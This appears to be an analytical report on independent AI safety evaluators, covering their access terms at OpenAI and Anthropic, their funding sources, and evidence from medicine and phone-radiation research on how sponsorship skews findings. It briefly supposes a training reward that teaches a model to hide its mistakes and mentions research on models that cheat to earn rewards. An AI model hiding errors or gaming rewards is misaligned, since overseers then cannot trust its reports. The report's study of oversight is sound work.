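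| Choice of assessors | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four organisations and must approve Transluce's individual staff |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better on access and somewhat better on publication. It is hard to say which company's terms on money are better. Both companies' terms are weak on the choice of assessors, and neither company has fully dealt with the conflict of interest that arises when people move between an examiner and the company it examines. Cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before such a move, weaken the pull of a future job but don't remove it.

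### Can OpenAI hold back bad findings?

Press reports give different impressions of OpenAI's power over what evaluators find. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much. UA.News reports that OpenAI has agreed not to conceal data just because it could be unfavourable.

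Both reports are accurate, but they omit some details of Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

A finding can be both embarrassing and confidential, though. Suppose Apollo discovers that one of the rewards OpenAI uses in training has taught a model to hide its mistakes, and the reward is a trade secret. Apollo could report that the training encouraged concealment, but might have to leave out how. The public would be warned, but other companies that use a similar reward wouldn't learn that they have the same problem, and outside scientists couldn't check the claim.

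Apollo can publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule would reasonably stop a researcher from publishing office gossip as fact, but it could also keep an employee's true and worrying account out of the report if the only other evidence is in files that Apollo can't see.

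Transluce's terms are stricter. It has editorial control over its report, but under the agreement it can't publish any results, good or bad, about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The team will have access to at least one such model. The restriction is odd for an embedded evaluator, since the main argument for working inside a company is that problems can appear in models the public hasn't seen.

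OpenAI can't hide those results from everyone, because Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee. The committee may be better placed to act than a newspaper reader, but the public will have to trust it to do so.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

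Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The three researchers argue that the November agreements fall short of Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He asked his colleagues why anyone was still negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

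The recently dismissed employees have a reason to criticise their former employer, but much of what they say about the agreements can be checked, and the evaluators' own documents support their claims about the limits to access. Their account of the dismissals is harder to assess, because outsiders don't know exactly what information they shared or what permission they had. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, or it would never let an evaluator in.

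Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo makes this worse by letting OpenAI choose which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious concern can't raise it with Apollo in confidence. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and the most useful employees may be ones OpenAI would rather not choose.

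### Bank examiners and the limits of a small team

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous behaviour before it hurts the public.

The biggest difference between METR and bank examiners is power. A bank can't turn its examiners away, and the regulator behind them can order it to change, whereas METR came at Anthropic's invitation and can't order it to do anything. If Anthropic ignores a warning, METR can only complain. But METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners usually keep confidential, so the public could learn more from METR. Audits required by law would be closer to the banking model.

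Because the arrangements are voluntary, both companies choose their own evaluators. So far they have chosen well, when they could have found more lenient ones. METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and Mowshowitz, who is critical of OpenAI's terms, calls its four evaluators credible.

The bigger problem may come when an agreement ends. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. It takes no money from OpenAI, so it would pass most tests for a financial conflict of interest, but it could lose that future access if OpenAI dislikes the report.

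Transluce isn't the only evaluator with this problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation that exists to test frontier models needs access to them, and only a few companies can provide that access. An evaluator that works with several of these companies risks less by upsetting one, which is another reason for Apollo's hope that outside assessment becomes the norm.

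The teams' small size is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that big banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Six people with employee-level access have many documents to read, and they also have to design their own tests. Krell's company works in AI security and could gain from demand for more auditing, but the Hugging Face review supports his point, since its three reviewers had only six days and had to hand much of their reading to unreliable AI agents.

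A small team of evaluators will probably miss less if it knows where to look. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident records, five of them serious, and the evaluators have time to read 100. If they choose at random, they have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one serious case. If employees point them to 200 suspicious records that include four of the five, and they read 100 of those at random, the chance rises to about 94%. But if the company sends them to 200 records that include none of the five, the chance falls to zero, which is worse than choosing at random from all 1,000.

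For this reason, encouraging staff to talk, as Anthropic does, may help more than adding a few evaluators, and OpenAI's list of approved employees may hinder evaluators more than it seems to. OpenAI's narrow questions make the work more manageable. Apollo has six people for four claims, while METR has six for most of what Anthropic does. A team that small can answer a few questions thoroughly or look broadly for surprises, but will struggle to do both. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which will depend partly on whether organisations such as METR can recruit and pay them.

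## Whether independent research is still short of money

Donors now put hundreds of millions of dollars a year into AI safety, so the shortage that Beckstead and Ord described in 2014 may have eased. METR raised about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and its chief executive says her problem is finding people. University researchers, groups that study present-day harms, and independent groups in China seem to have much less. Much of the new money that charities expect will come from shares in the companies that evaluators examine.

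### From the first grants to the FTX collapse

Much of the early money came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who runs their giving. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they gave $1 million in about 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a Californian non-profit, to help reduce the risk from AI. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit. At the time, OpenAI presented itself as a safety project, so the grant probably looked like support for independent research. Today outside researchers need OpenAI's permission to examine its unreleased models.

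Open Philanthropy, which the couple set up to direct their giving, became one of the field's biggest funders. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to attract other donors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Forbes India puts the couple's giving at more than $4 billion so far, including over $600 million in the 2025 financial year, but these totals cover every cause they support. The largest share has gone to global health work such as malaria prevention.

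The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was briefly another large source of funding. Its foundation's Future Fund promised grants to groups linked to effective altruism, and those that had counted on the money lost it when FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy administrators also clawed back grants already paid.

Nobody keeps an official count of what donors spend on AI safety. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year, and forecasts more than $1 billion in 2027. The range is wide, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

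### METR's finances

In October 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's tax filing for that year, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, shows contributions of $13.6 million. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

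METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with a surplus of $5.4 million. The surplus equals its entire net assets, so METR had apparently started the year with nothing in reserve. It would have covered only about eight months of spending, so it doesn't mean METR had more money than it could use.

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in all. On 14 August 2026, it announced that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months, more than five times the contributions it received in the whole of 2024. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so METR's yearly income may have grown by less. Still, the commitments were far more than METR had asked for nine months earlier.

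METR could spend the $71 million in under two and a half years. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC. If 50 people cost $600,000 each, including benefits and office costs, METR would spend $30 million a year.

Other evaluators have raised large sums. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Vals AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a $40 million funding round in August, though its investors will want a return.

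| Date | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | $1 million | Gift from Tuna and Moskovitz to the Future of Life Institute | Forbes India |
| 2017 | $30 million | Their gift to OpenAI's non-profit | Forbes India |
| 2024 | $13.6 million | All contributions to METR that year | ProPublica |
| October 2024 | About $38 million | Audacious Project money for METR and RAND | METR |
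| Six months to August 2026 | About $71 million | Commitments to METR | METR |
| Reported September 2026 | $36 million | Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | Stan |
| August 2026 | $40 million | Investment in Vals AI | CNBC |
| 2026 | $250–600 million a year | One author's estimate for all Western AI safety philanthropy | ChinaTalk |

### The comparison with company spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about ten thousand times METR's commitments.

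The ratio compares very different things. Capital expenditure buys lasting assets, here mostly data centres and their chips, and the companies expect customers to pay for it eventually. METR mainly needs people, and salaries made up about half of its spending in 2024. It doesn't have to build a data centre to test a model, and AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

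METR is also only one charity. The $725 billion is between 1,200 and 2,900 times ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole field. That ratio is still enormous, but it doesn't show whether another million dollars would pay for useful research that nobody is doing, because a field could be tiny next to the industry it studies and still have all the money it can use. The companies' wealth matters more directly when they compete with evaluators for staff.

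### The shortage of people

Before the new commitments, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, appealed for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that the main limit on METR's work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limited hiring "to some degree" because AI companies were offering such high pay. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she later told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire despite having raised substantial funding, and that the problem was talent, not money.

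METR's pay has risen. Nobody listed in its 2024 tax filing earned a salary of more than $270,000, even including pay from a related organisation. At the time of the Business Insider interview, METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A typical employee earns less than these maximums, but they suggest that a good researcher costs a lot more than two years ago.

Hiring one more researcher can cost much more than that researcher's salary. Suppose an evaluator employs 40 people at $400,000 each and can attract five more only by offering $500,000. If it raises everyone's pay to match, its wage bill rises from $16 million to $22.5 million. The five recruits have cost $6.5 million, or $1.3 million each. An evaluator in this position could truthfully call its problem either a shortage of people or a shortage of money.

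Higher pay also does little for the field if evaluators only hire from one another. It helps when they attract people from AI companies, as METR did with Tom Cunningham from OpenAI, or train newcomers. But AI companies are also hiring outside experts. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists some who joined them in the first half of 2026, including Chad Jones, whose model of how much to spend on AI safety appeared in 2025.

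Funders seem to be looking for good researchers as well. Rishub Jain, a former Google DeepMind researcher, asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses. Jake Mendel, who helps run its technical safety funding, told him to come back with a more ambitious proposal, which suggests that the funder was not short of money. Jain and a colleague have now raised $6.5 million for a new non-profit, Sampura Research, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit.

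But Jain had worked on a Nobel Prize-winning project, and less famous applicants may find it harder to raise money. Lack of funding was still a substantial obstacle in Bo and colleagues' survey, so money can be plentiful for well-known people with ties to the main funders while others struggle to pay for a single study.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money". He was asking who will keep paying evaluators, and one evaluator raising a large sum does not answer that. Donors can give an evaluator a good start, but checking every frontier model every year would need steady income.

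### Computing power and access

Money could solve some of evaluators' practical problems. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that larger tests were using more and more computing power, making some too expensive to run. Test materials can also be expensive. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the test.

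One frontier AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the model would be looking for weaknesses in other people's systems, so the test itself could be dangerous.

Other problems would remain even with unlimited money. Some testers told Axios that they now had days to study a model before its release, when they used to have weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the company limited how many requests they could send. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why deadlines are short, access is limited and tests are expensive. That seems right about the deadlines and access, but a company's goodwill wouldn't lower the price of a software flaw.

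METR's November report on Anthropic shows that an important study can be cheap once researchers are inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Even at METR's highest advertised salary, the four would have earned only about $425,000 in total for those weeks.

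But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said that it was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. That may well be true, and a bigger grant wouldn't have given outside researchers access to the evidence. Without it, they couldn't properly check the conclusion, on a question that matters a great deal to how soon the most extreme risks might arrive.

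### Tests for known dangers and the search for new ones

Most of METR's new money will go to studying known dangers. METR says it will fund work on what AI systems can do on their own, whether AI is speeding up its own development, systems that monitor AI agents, and risk assessments. It will also investigate incidents. That is closer to a search for unknown dangers, because an incident can reveal something nobody had thought to test for, although the harm may already have happened by then.

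METR's November 2025 progress report described a plan even closer to horizon scanning. METR wanted to start tracking unintended behaviour by AI models systematically over time, which could reveal an odd pattern before it caused an accident. But this was an extra project for 2026, alongside the three main lines of work.

Jain's new non-profit is building what it calls a judge, in which people and AI systems work together to spot unsafe behaviour, and will compare this judge with others on a public leaderboard. His co-founder, Joshua Jacob, says they want to prepare for much more capable models rather than for any specific harm. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks the industry already relies too much on general tests. She points out that doctors judge a drug as a treatment for a particular illness, at a particular dose. Her approach would probably find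 more of the problems in AI's ordinary uses, but could easily miss a danger that doesn't belong to any of them.

The published funding totals don't separate open-ended searches from tests. Donors have reason to prefer tests, because a researcher who proposes one can say in advance what the money will produce.

A search needn't cost much, however. If an organiser paid 30 experts $1,500 a day for ten days each, the total would be $450,000, less than METR's top advertised salary. Running costs would add to this, but any large funder could still afford it. If there are too few searches for new AI risks, the more likely reasons are that funders lack interest and researchers lack access to the evidence that companies hold.

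Bigger funds don't necessarily mean more safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit side, said in 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, "AI resilience" and community programmes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the plan in *AI #161 Part 2*, doesn't object to curing diseases, but complains that the foundation is doing too little to make sure advanced AI goes well, which he says is its purpose. Still, 5% of $1 billion would be $50 million, which could make a big difference to a field of this size.

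### Present-day harms and university posts

Groups that study AI's current harms seem to receive smaller grants. The AI Now Institute received $2 million in February 2026 from Humanity AI, an initiative of the MacArthur Foundation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round* page. Redwood Research's grant was 18 times as large. The gap fits AlgorithmWatch's complaint that donors who worry about extinction have outsized resources, though two grants are too few to show how money is divided across the field.

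Research on AI's economic effects can attract more money, some of it from people who build AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI helped raise $60 million for a study of unconditional cash payments and gave $14 million himself, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). The study followed 3,000 people on lower incomes for three years, with about a third receiving $1,000 a month and the rest $50.

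Those payments would come to about $40 million, which left only around a third of the budget for research and running costs. The study also tested a possible remedy for job losses, not whether AI causes them. The study is useful, but the public wouldn't learn much from it about the risks of OpenAI's products.

Universities have trouble competing with AI companies for staff. Hashim gives median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000 for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. More university posts would help people who value the freedom to choose a subject, and would cost far less than matching company pay. But Hashim thinks access may tempt academics even more than money, and universities can't offer access to unreleased models.

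### China's missing donors

In China, independent AI safety groups are short of money, and the law is a large part of the reason. The ChinaTalk article says such groups have "basically no money", though China has plenty of people who could fund them. It cites Forbes, which counts 539 Chinese billionaires worth a total of $2.2 trillion and 989 American billionaires worth $8.4 trillion. The American billionaires are nearly four times as rich in total, but American charities received 27 times as much in donations in 2023 ($557 billion, against $21 billion in China), so a lack of wealth explains only part of the gap in donations.

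China's Charity Law of 2016 allows private giving but requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. It also places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors can safely support health and education, which received 37% and 25% of donations in 2023, but giving to a group that might question the state's plans for AI is less safe. Corruption scandals have also made many people wary of charities.

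Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A second law from 2016 requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, with the public security authorities supervising them. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80–90% of their money from abroad. In the years after the law, they came to get 80–90% from within China.

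Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023, compared with 7% in the United States. A Chinese group that found a legal way to raise money might therefore still depend on companies, which would make it harder for the group to criticise the AI industry.

In China, state institutions do most of the research on AI risk. The largest include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a dedicated safety programme but also develops its own models. In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it is a network of people employed elsewhere, without its own budget or staff. State funding frees researchers from commercial pressure, but it makes it hard to pursue questions that officials don't yet care about, which is a serious weakness when looking for emerging dangers.

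The ChinaTalk author met talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, but most could only do it as a hobby. There are a few posts in state bodies and an underfunded path through a PhD, and some companies sell safety services. China seems to be shorter of jobs in the field than of people who want them, which is almost the opposite of METR's problem.

### Donations from AI company staff

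Future donations could be far larger than any the field has seen. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price the pledges are worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the co-founders gave 1% of this to AI safety in one year, that would be $1.12 billion, about two to four and a half times what ChinaTalk estimates that all Western donors give.

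Nobody knows how much AI wealth will go to AI safety, or when. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price could fall before then. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours global health as well as AI safety. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that figure covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

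Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming tied to the value of the companies under scrutiny. Suppose an evaluator has an annual budget of $10 million and gets $6 million of it from people who hold shares in one AI company. If the share price and their gifts both halve, the evaluator loses $3 million a year and may have to dismiss staff just as the company is looking for safety work to cut. This would be less sudden than the FTX collapse, since nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned money. But the evaluator would have a financial reason to hope that its findings don't upset investors.

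For now, the warning is overstated in METR's case. METR's named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of them have no obvious reason to care about Anthropic's share price.

Moskovitz's position is more awkward. He invested in Anthropic in 2021, and his stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. He and Tuna had already moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large profit would go to charity. Tuna told Forbes India that this was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They don't gain personally when Anthropic does well, but they have more to give away. Moskovitz is also the biggest funder of Coefficient Giving. It supports Redwood Research, which has investigated Anthropic's main rival.

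Donors from AI companies may also avoid groups that want to stop the companies' work. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. She has an obvious reason to be annoyed, and a funder could turn her down simply because it thinks a pause is a bad idea. Transformer, which reports the accusation, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

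Anthropic bans financial ties with its outside reviewers, but they could still depend on donations from employees who own shares in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, has pointed out that its staff could become a major source of donations for such reviewers.

In her earlier appeal, Barnes was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This will probably cost it a lot of money, and it is good evidence that METR takes the problem seriously.

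The rule may not keep all of this money out. METR also receives grants from the Astralis Foundation and from Longview Philanthropy's funds, which pool gifts from many donors. Transformer expects Astralis and Longview to benefit from donations from Anthropic's staff. If an employee gives to one of these funds and its managers independently choose METR, the employee hasn't directed the donation. That is safer than a direct gift, because no single employee can threaten to withdraw METR's grant. But if most of a fund's money comes from Anthropic's staff, its managers will have their own reasons to keep those donors happy.

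## Whether funding changes what researchers report

METR's refusal of donations from AI company staff makes sense only if money can change what researchers report, which is hard to measure. If company-funded papers report less risk than others, the company may have picked researchers who already thought the risk was small, which is the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team describe. Company-funded researchers may also study different questions, and a paper on coding errors will sound less alarming than one on biological weapons. Comparisons of published papers also leave out unpublished results.

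Missing results can mislead readers even when every published result is honestly reported. If a drug is exactly as good as its rival and its maker runs 20 trials, the drug might by luck come out ahead in 10 and behind in 10. If the maker then publishes all 10 good results and only 2 of the bad ones, readers will see a drug that came out ahead in 10 of 12 trials. Checking those 12 trials for errors won't reveal the problem.

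### What medicine has measured

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects findings because many teams with different sponsors test the same products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a review by Cochrane, an international network that collects and grades medical evidence. The latest version, from 2017, draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

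Cochrane's 2020 review, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, combined 21 studies to see whether experts with a financial conflict of interest recommended products more often. It is closer to AI risk assessment than reviews of trials are, because it covers experts' judgements.

The table gives the main results of both reviews. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common among sponsored studies or experts with conflicts of interest. If the 95% interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

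| Outcome | Evidence | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored studies (2017 review): favourable results on effectiveness | 25 papers | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 papers | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Favourable conclusions | 29 papers | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 papers | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Experts with conflicts (2020 review): favourable treatment guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
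| Favourable advisory committee reports | 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Favourable opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Favourable literature reviews | 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four kinds of document | The same documents | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

The 2017 reviewers rated the evidence as moderate on effectiveness, low on conclusions and very low on harms. This weakens the case for applying their figures to AI, since research on AI risk is mostly research on harm.

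The 2020 results are also less firm than the combined figure suggests. None of the four kinds of document shows a clear difference on its own, and the reviewers hadn't planned to combine them. Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that might differ in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered. Another study examined a professional stake rather than a financial one. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but there were only 12 guidelines, and the interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77. Career interests may well matter as much as money, but this study is very little evidence either way.

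The sponsored drug and device studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Worse methods therefore don't explain the gap, and the 2017 reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, probably found most of the explanation. She collected trials that compared the same antidepressants or antipsychotics under different sponsors, so differences in the questions companies study couldn't explain the results. For example, Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across her sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial,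 and it was 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement. Her first analysis covered 509 published trials, according to ScienceBlog.

The trials had similar lengths, doses and patients regardless of who funded them. But trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and when Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, most of the gap disappeared. Cochrane assesses one study at a time, so its checks would have missed this selective publication.

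The gap also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices in medical research changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease. Still, the gap was smaller among trials on the American government's register than among trials that weren't on it.

### What carries over to AI

Selective publication is probably the problem that carries over best to AI research, and it could be worse there. AI conferences and journals generally don't require researchers to register a test before running it, so nobody outside a company can count the tests it ran but never published.

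Oostrom also found that drug companies choose weaker drugs to compare with their own. An AI developer can similarly compare a new model with an older one that behaved badly. AI reports, too, can draw stronger conclusions than their results support, and METR complained that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did this.

The size of the effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI research, and even the direction may not. A drug company wants its drug to win every trial. An AI company usually wants its model to look safe, but it can sometimes gain from an alarming result. Sponsors may also have more room to influence the results of AI tests. Oostrom notes that researchers have fewer choices in drug trials than in social science. AI testing seems closer to social science, because testers have to decide how to question the model, which tools to give it and what counts as a failure.

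### Research on the dangers of mobile phones

Drug trials mostly measure benefits, but Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006) looked at research on a possible danger. Their review, *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, covered 59 laboratory experiments on whether the kind of radiation mobile phones give off affects people's brain activity, hormones, thinking or well-being.

Four of the 12 experiments funded solely by the telecommunications industry (33%) reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with nine of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities (82%). The odds of reporting an effect were therefore 4 to 8 in the first group and 9 to 2 in the second, an odds ratio of 0.11. With so few studies, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.78, but even at 0.78, industry-funded studies would report effects less often. Adjusting for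 study quality and other factors, one at a time, made little difference.

Another 14 experiments received both industry and independent funding. Ten of them (71%) reported an effect, and as a group they had the best methods. This is mildly encouraging for people who want researchers to work with companies, though the sample is small.

Huss and colleagues couldn't tell which funding produced the most accurate results. They pointed out that public agencies and charities might favour researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who could overestimate the effects. They left out an experiment funded by a company that sold shields against the radiation and presumably stood to gain from findings of harm.

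A rough calculation suggests that the results of both groups could have been skewed. The typical publicly funded study reported ten outcomes, and the typical industry study reported 17 or 18. If the radiation did nothing and the outcomes were independent, about 40% of the publicly funded studies and 59% of the industry studies would have had at least one significant effect by chance. The publicly funded studies reported effects much more often than that, and the industry studies less often. Related outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which lowers both percentages, so the calculation gives a reason to doubt the results but doesn't show that they were skewed.

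Later research doesn't obviously favour the publicly funded side. *A review of potential health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure* covers 17 studies of thinking, behaviour and sleep in children and adolescents. The results were inconsistent, and where problems were associated with phone use, the reviewers thought habits and lifestyle were a more likely cause than radiation. Those studies covered different people and different outcomes from the laboratory experiments, so they don't settle which side was right. But the industry-funded researchers may have been closer to the truth, even if their sponsors had influenced what they published.

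### Comparisons of company and university papers

The main comparisons of company and university AI research have covered subjects and vocabulary, not findings. In an early example, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 for terms connected with social impact, such as "AI safety", "privacy" and "security". They used affiliations to separate company papers from university papers. The shares containing these terms differed by only 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.0). They concluded that the idea of academics' ethical "superiority" did not hold up.

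A word count can't support that claim. A paper that promotes a secure product counts the same as one that exposes a privacy leak. The search also covered reference lists, so a purely technical paper could count because it cited one article on privacy. The results suggest that company researchers weren't avoiding the subject, but they don't show whether those researchers found fewer problems.

The university papers were also an imperfect comparison group, because between 15% and 20% of the papers without a company author acknowledged a company, for instance for funding. Only three of more than ten thousand papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

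Company papers also took up two fashionable topics about two years before university papers did. If universities tend to follow companies, comparing the two will understate the companies' influence, because both groups will have moved in the same direction.

Hagendorff and Meding thought that only detailed qualitative research could show how conflicts of interest affect this field. Asking researchers whether they feel biased won't be enough. The two note that medical studies have found that doctors who say money doesn't influence them are influenced anyway.

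In the newer comparison by Strauss and colleagues, companies gave high-stakes uses of AI a slightly smaller share of their research than universities did. The gap varies by subject. Medical settings account for about 0.6% of company papers and 1.5% of university ones. Persuasion, flattery, addictive features and models that cheat to earn rewards together account for about 0.4% in both groups, and audits and disclosure for just under 0.5%. These subjects are awkward for companies, so if self-interest alone explained the pattern, the difference should be bigger. The counts are tiny, though, with only six company papers in the persuasion group. Strauss and colleagues found no company or university papers on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

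Company research also reaches more readers. Company papers averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for university papers, and had more citations in total even though there were less than half as many of them. Even a modest slant in company papers could therefore strongly affect what the field believes.

Published papers may also cover a shrinking share of what companies know. Companies' published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite a suggestion that DeepMind was publishing less for competitive reasons. If so, comparisons of published work would become less and less informative.

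Neither study compared what researchers with different funders reported on the same question about AI, such as how often a particular model deceives its users. Oostrom made that kind of comparison for antidepressants.

### What researchers say worries them

If company pay shapes what researchers believe, company staff should have different worries from academics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey that can partly test this. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, but the analysed responses come to only 4.3% of the invitations.

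One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, putting each answer in up to three. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was consistent between academia and industry.

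This counts against a simple story of bias in either direction. We would expect fewer company staff to name extinction as a risk if their employers taught them to play it down, and more to name it if companies spread fear of extinction to advertise their technology.

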